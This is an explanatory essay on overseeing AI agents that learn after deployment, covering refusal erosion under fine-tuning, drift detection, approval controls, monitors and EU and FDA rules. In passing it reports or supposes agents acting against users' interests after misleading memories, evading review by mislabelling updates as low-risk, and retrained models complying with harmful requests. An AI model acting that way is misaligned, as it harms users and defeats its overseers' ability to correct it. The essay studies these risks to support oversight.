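In the long term, Barez would prefer to check whether the parts of a model that produce refusals still work. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might also see a feature weaken before the model's behaviour changed. Barez acknowledges that nobody yet has mature tools for tracking such features while a model learns.

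The results of Guo and colleagues show why the choice of feature matters. They measured, at each layer of the model, how strongly it was leaning towards refusing a harmful request:

margin = score of the strongest refusal word − score of the strongest compliance word

In the safe version, the margin was positive by the last layers. After the model was trained on harmless examples, the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher, so the model complied. Copying the safe version's final-layer activity into the retrained model recovered 96.9% of the original margin. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise found that models could still detect harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

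A check that tested only whether the model still recognised harm would therefore have passed a model that complied with most harmful requests. The check also has to test whether recognition leads to refusal. The margin could be useful here because it can shrink gradually. If it fell from 5 to 1, say, evaluators would have a warning while the model was still refusing every prompt. However, Guo and colleagues measured it at the first word of the answer, and many current agents write out long reasoning before they act. *RefusalGuard* (2026) offers some support for the general approach because protecting the internal structure behind refusals during training on mathematics preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA training did.

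If the office agent learns only through notes, its weights never change, and comparing them with the approved version's would reveal nothing. The company may not have access to them anyway if it rents the model. It can examine the notes. Leshin, Shah and Timmis, in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, convert an agent's instruction file into a list of numbers before and after each edit. They then measure how far the edit moved the file in a direction associated with some trait:

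score = trait direction · (file after − file before)

They learned the direction from labelled edits and tested the method on only 68 pairs of files. The score takes little enough computation to run on every edit, so it could help decide which edits need a full behavioural test. But it could miss a note that is harmless in itself, such as a record of one generous refund.

The company can see how such notes affect the agent by running the same prompts twice, once with its memory and once with the memory empty. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, models given a misleading history of past successes acted against users' or employers' interests in most cases, while the same models without that history never did.

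## Deciding who approves what the agent learns

Detecting drift does little good unless somebody has the authority to stop an update or undo it. When an agent runs its own learning, it is hard to tell who has that authority, because the agent might make dozens of small changes a day, some based on replies from people who don't know that the agent has turned their words into a rule. A company has to decide beforehand who controls each part of the learning loop.

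### Dividing the five decisions

For the hypothetical invoice agent, the table suggests separating low-stakes updates, such as a note about where one supplier prints its invoice number, from high-stakes ones, such as a rule that changes who gets paid.

| Decision | Low stakes | High stakes | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a gap? | Agent, with a threshold that a supervisor sets | Supervisor, who lists cases that always count, such as changed bank details | The agent raises no alarm when it is confidently wrong |
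| What is worth learning? | Agent, within approved topics | Supervisor, plus an outside body if the law regulates the new task | The choice of tasks determines what the agent is for |
| Whom to ask? | Agent | Supervisor names the role, and separate software picks the person | An agent might otherwise favour lenient colleagues |
| Which answers to believe? | Person asked | Supervisor, after a second person has answered independently | The person asked knows the case but may have no authority over the rule |
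| Which updates to keep? | Agent, if the update passes a fixed test | Supervisor, with an outside auditor checking a sample | A bad rule repeats its mistake on every later invoice |

Whether to believe an answer and whether to keep the resulting update are separate decisions, because the update may go beyond the answer. Suppose a clerk writes "put this one under category 31" about a single invoice. The agent might turn that into "environmental purchases go under category 31", a rule the clerk never saw. If the rule affects payments, somebody other than the clerk should approve it. Accounts departments often separate duties in the same way, so that the employee who adds a supplier to the system can't also approve its first invoice.

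An outside body is more useful when mistakes would harm people who had no say in the arrangement, such as patients or job applicants. It has little reason to review what an agent learns about invoice layouts.

Large AI developers face a similar question about their own staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for providers of general-purpose AI. Under the code, providers assign four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to the invented company, but the point about resources does, because a purchasing manager who can veto a rule has very little control without time to read it.

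### From an answer to a working rule

Suppose the clerk has told the invented agent where to file carbon-removal credits. The answer could pass through five controls before it becomes a permanent rule:

1. **Limits on topics and sources.** Settings that the agent can't edit allow it to learn cost categories but not payment rules, and to learn from staff but not from text inside invoices.
2. **A waiting area.** The agent files this one invoice as the clerk said, and stores the general rule as a proposal that doesn't yet affect other invoices.
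3. **An acceptance test.** Software files a set of old, audited invoices with and without the proposed rule and compares the results.
4. **Staged release.** For two weeks the rule only produces suggestions, which the clerk confirms or rejects. It then takes effect in one department before the others.
5. **Rollback.** If the rule turns out to be wrong, the company withdraws it and rechecks every invoice it affected.

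The size of the acceptance test determines how much it can show. If the rule spoils none of 300 randomly chosen old invoices, the company can be about 95% confident that it would spoil fewer than 1% of similar ones, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Because the old invoices include no carbon-removal credits, the test can detect damage to earlier skills but can't show that the new rule is right. To check that, the company needs a few fresh examples from the clerk.

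Tests can also miss a change in a program's behaviour. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 500 deliberate changes to the behaviour of programs, all of which passed the programs' existing tests. For example, a scoring program might accept answers with a similar meaning when its documentation called for an exact match.

Rollback depends on a log that links each update to its label and source. An entry in the invented office might look like this:

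| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Update | File carbon-removal credits under category 31 |
| Cause | An invoice that fitted no category |
| Label source | Accounts clerk, in reply to a question |
| Exact question | "I would file this under professional services. Is that right?" |
| Test result | No change in 300 old invoices |
| Approved by | Purchasing manager |
| Used on | 14 invoices |
| Later updates that rely on it | One note about solar panels |

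The log should include the exact question because its wording may have influenced the answer. If the clerk was wrong, the company can use the last two fields to see what else to check.

Some parts of the system should stay fixed whatever the agent learns. In the article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests separating stable components, which hold safety behaviour, from components that learn. This is difficult inside a language model, where the same weights serve both purposes, but much easier in the surrounding program. The payment software could block payments to a changed bank account until a person has phoned the supplier, whatever the agent's memory contains. The agent must not have permission to edit the payment software, the log or the acceptance test.

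### Why a weight update is harder to undo

A company can delete a bad note, but Barez points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Later training builds on the altered weights, so subtracting the original change wouldn't restore the old behaviour.

The dependable method is to restore an earlier copy and train again. Suppose the invented agent retrains every night, learns a false rule on night 12, and the company finds out after night 30. The company has to load the copy from night 11, remove the false label and repeat 19 nights of training. It then has to test the result as a new version, because nobody has used it. Some of the other labels from those nights may be unsuitable too, because the false rule would have changed which questions the agent asked.

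Notes have a milder form of the same problem. By the time the company deletes a rule, the agent may have used it to file 200 invoices and written other notes based on it.

### Whether approval defeats the purpose

An agent that needs permission for every update is hardly running its own learning. The company would have moved the job from an engineer to a manager who knows less about the software and has other work to do. The agent would also keep repeating a known mistake while the correction waited for approval.

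This is a good argument against approving everything, but approval can depend on the risk of an update and how easily the company could reverse it. A review is worth its cost if

p × d × L − c > 0

where p is the chance that the update is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss the review would prevent and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. The loss has two parts:

L = harm per day × days until somebody notices + cost of undoing it

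The table uses made-up figures, with p = 5%, d = 80% and c = $2.

| Update | Harm per day | Days unnoticed | Cost of undoing | L | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on one supplier's layout | $1 | 5 | $1 | $6 | −$1.76 |
| Rule for a new cost category | $12 | 60 | $30 | $750 | $28.00 |
| The same lesson, trained into the weights | $12 | 60 | $2,000 | $2,720 | $106.80 |
| Rule allowing payment without a purchase order | $500 | 30 | $50 | $15,050 | $600.00 |

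With these figures, the agent should save a note without approval whenever L is below $50. The second and third rows contain the same lesson, but reviewing the weight update is worth almost four times as much because undoing it costs more. (A real review of a weight update would also cost more than $2, since the reviewer would have to run tests instead of reading a sentence.)

The weak point of this reply is that somebody has to estimate L before the update has had any effect. The customer-service agent became too generous with refunds after a single favourable rating, which few reviewers would have considered dangerous. The risks of many low-risk updates can also add up. The invented company could have a supervisor read 20 randomly chosen low-risk updates each week, and could retest the whole agent once its notes have changed by more than a set amount. Barez proposes limits of this second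 kind for deployed models but adds that nobody has fully developed them. Fixed software should sort updates into risk groups by what they affect, because an agent that did its own sorting could avoid review by labelling everything low-risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar approach to medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA would assess how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a largely supportive response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Neither criterion covers how easily someone could reverse a change, which deserves at least as much weight when the output is a lasting rule.

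### How developers supervise agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The agents were writing software rather than updating themselves, but the developers, like the invented company's supervisor, had to approve work that arrived faster than anyone could comfortably read it.

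The researchers identified four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits, such as lists of things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions. They then planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Most of the oversight they described was review after the agent had finished.

Developers varied widely in how closely they supervised agents. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly what the code did. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, and some had never changed the default settings. Even careful developers found review slow, partly because they understood code less well when they hadn't written it. When an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else. A waiting area could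 spare reviewers some of this checking by showing only the difference between the old and new rules and preventing any other change.

To keep up, developers relied on four shortcuts. The second column of the table applies each to the invented invoice agent.

| Shortcut | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan mentions one new category, but the update also alters an old one |
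| Treating passed tests as proof of correctness | The test set contains no invoices for solar panels |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | A wrong exception in a long rule looks normal |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A clerk approves a foreign tax rule that nobody in the office understands |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line looked legitimate. Another gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, which is weak reassurance because models often make the same mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but with such shortcuts, a rule requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that the approver understood what they approved.

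Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the developers were using older agents. The interviews show which shortcuts people use but not how often errors get through.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to check less carefully as requests pile up. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe conditions that could cause it, such as large volumes of code and repeated reviews, but they didn't measure whether anyone's attention declined. Hospitals have a related problem. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so an override wasn't necessarily a mistake, but people who dismiss nearly every warning can easily dismiss an important one.

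Suppose reviewing 40 trivial notes a day tires the invented company's supervisor so much that the chance of noticing an error falls from 80% to 20%. The value of reviewing the payment rule then drops from $600 to $148.50. Asking for approval of harmless notes would therefore waste the supervisor's time and make the most important review less reliable.

The company could measure d by planting a few bad updates in the waiting area each month and removing them afterwards. If the supervisor approves half of them, d is about 50%, and the company should send fewer updates for approval or share the work among more people.

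Software could also choose what deserves a person's attention, though it isn't yet very good at this. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on records of real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model was given only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked. The best score was about 0.52 out of 1. Arranging the record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses raised the scores of seven of the eight models, in one case from 0.38 to 0.48. A monitor like this could add updates to the supervisor's list, but the company shouldn't let it remove any.

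### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act lets systems keep learning after release. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are safety-related parts of regulated products or systems intended for sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but the EU postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the requirements will apply to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

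Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider, the company responsible for putting the system on the market, specified it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

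The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs, as when an agent retrains on its own guesses. Article 15(4) of the Act's 2024 text requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs.

Planned learning is hard to distinguish from a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explores the distinction through a hypothetical retailer with a tool that ranks job applicants. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

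| Change to the hiring tool | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| It also assesses staff for promotion, using new data and video analysis | Probably, if the first assessment didn't anticipate this |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, but not if the provider planned and assessed it |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, since the risk may change although the code and data don't |
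| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

CERRE's hospital example is closer to a group of agents that learn from one another. One system estimates a patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate. The alarm system may then perform worse because the new estimates are unlike those it was tested on. The patient's risk has changed even though neither system has had a substantial modification.

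Tasks an agent chooses for itself fit the exception poorly. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes permitted learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that gets better at ranking applicants is adapting an existing function, but if it teaches itself to assess current staff, it has added a new function.

Filing invoices isn't a listed high-risk use, so the high-risk rules wouldn't require approval for the invented agent to learn cost categories. But its use might become high-risk if it learned which colleagues answer quickly and correctly, then gave them more of the work. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists tools for managing workers as high-risk, and the Act itself covers systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. It is unclear whether "intended" applies to a habit the agent acquired by itself.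 A company that deliberately gives a system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, but CERRE considers that rule badly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

### What the FDA allows

Medical device manufacturers can get FDA approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

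The planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), and the plan must state whether each is made automatically or by hand. The plan can cover both continuous and periodic updates. Automatic updates need limits on how far they can go, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The law firm Knobbe Martens adds that the manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria beforehand and describe the changes in the device's labelling. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that falls outside its plan or fails the plan's criteria.

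The plan for a hypothetical device that helps doctors recognise skin cancer might allow retraining on new images every three months, provided that the device still detects at least 95% of cancers in a fixed test. If the device identified many images of an unfamiliar rash and trained itself to diagnose it, the plan wouldn't cover that change, even if every diagnosis was correct.

The FDA has not yet decided how to treat devices built on generative AI. On 18 August, it announced a discussion paper about how to assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). More than 500 comments contained competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

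Both systems approve a range of learning in advance, but an open-world agent is most useful when it meets something nobody listed. The EU may leave more room, since CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, while the FDA expects specific changes. For a regulated product, it would be sensible to let the device detect the unfamiliar rash, ask doctors about it and set the labelled images aside. The manufacturer could then use them to train a new version and apply for approval.

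### Who is responsible for what the agent learned

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance salesperson then uses it every day, and this ordinary use gradually changes the model until it discriminates illegally.

The salesperson caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer might have detected it but no longer controlled what the model learned. Wilf-Townsend points out that AI laboratories are natural targets for regulation today because they understand their models and determine what the models can do. Learning after release would transfer some of that control to users, who usually know much less about the models. Regulators might respond by monitoring each user's copy, which would raise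 privacy problems, or by restricting how developers let their models change.

Wilf-Townsend leaves liability an open question. In the invented office, it would be unfair to blame the clerk, who answered one question in good faith and never saw the resulting rule. The company decided which rules needed approval, so it should be responsible for a bad rule it allowed through. The vendor should be responsible for failures in the controls it supplied, such as an incomplete log or a rollback that didn't work.

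This division works only if people can trace the harm to a particular update. If the rule is stored in a note, they can check the log to see who supplied the answer and who approved the rule. Barez warns that after a change to the weights, the cause could be the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two. Until somebody can tell these causes apart, the invented company has good reason to keep rules about payments in notes rather than in the model's weights.
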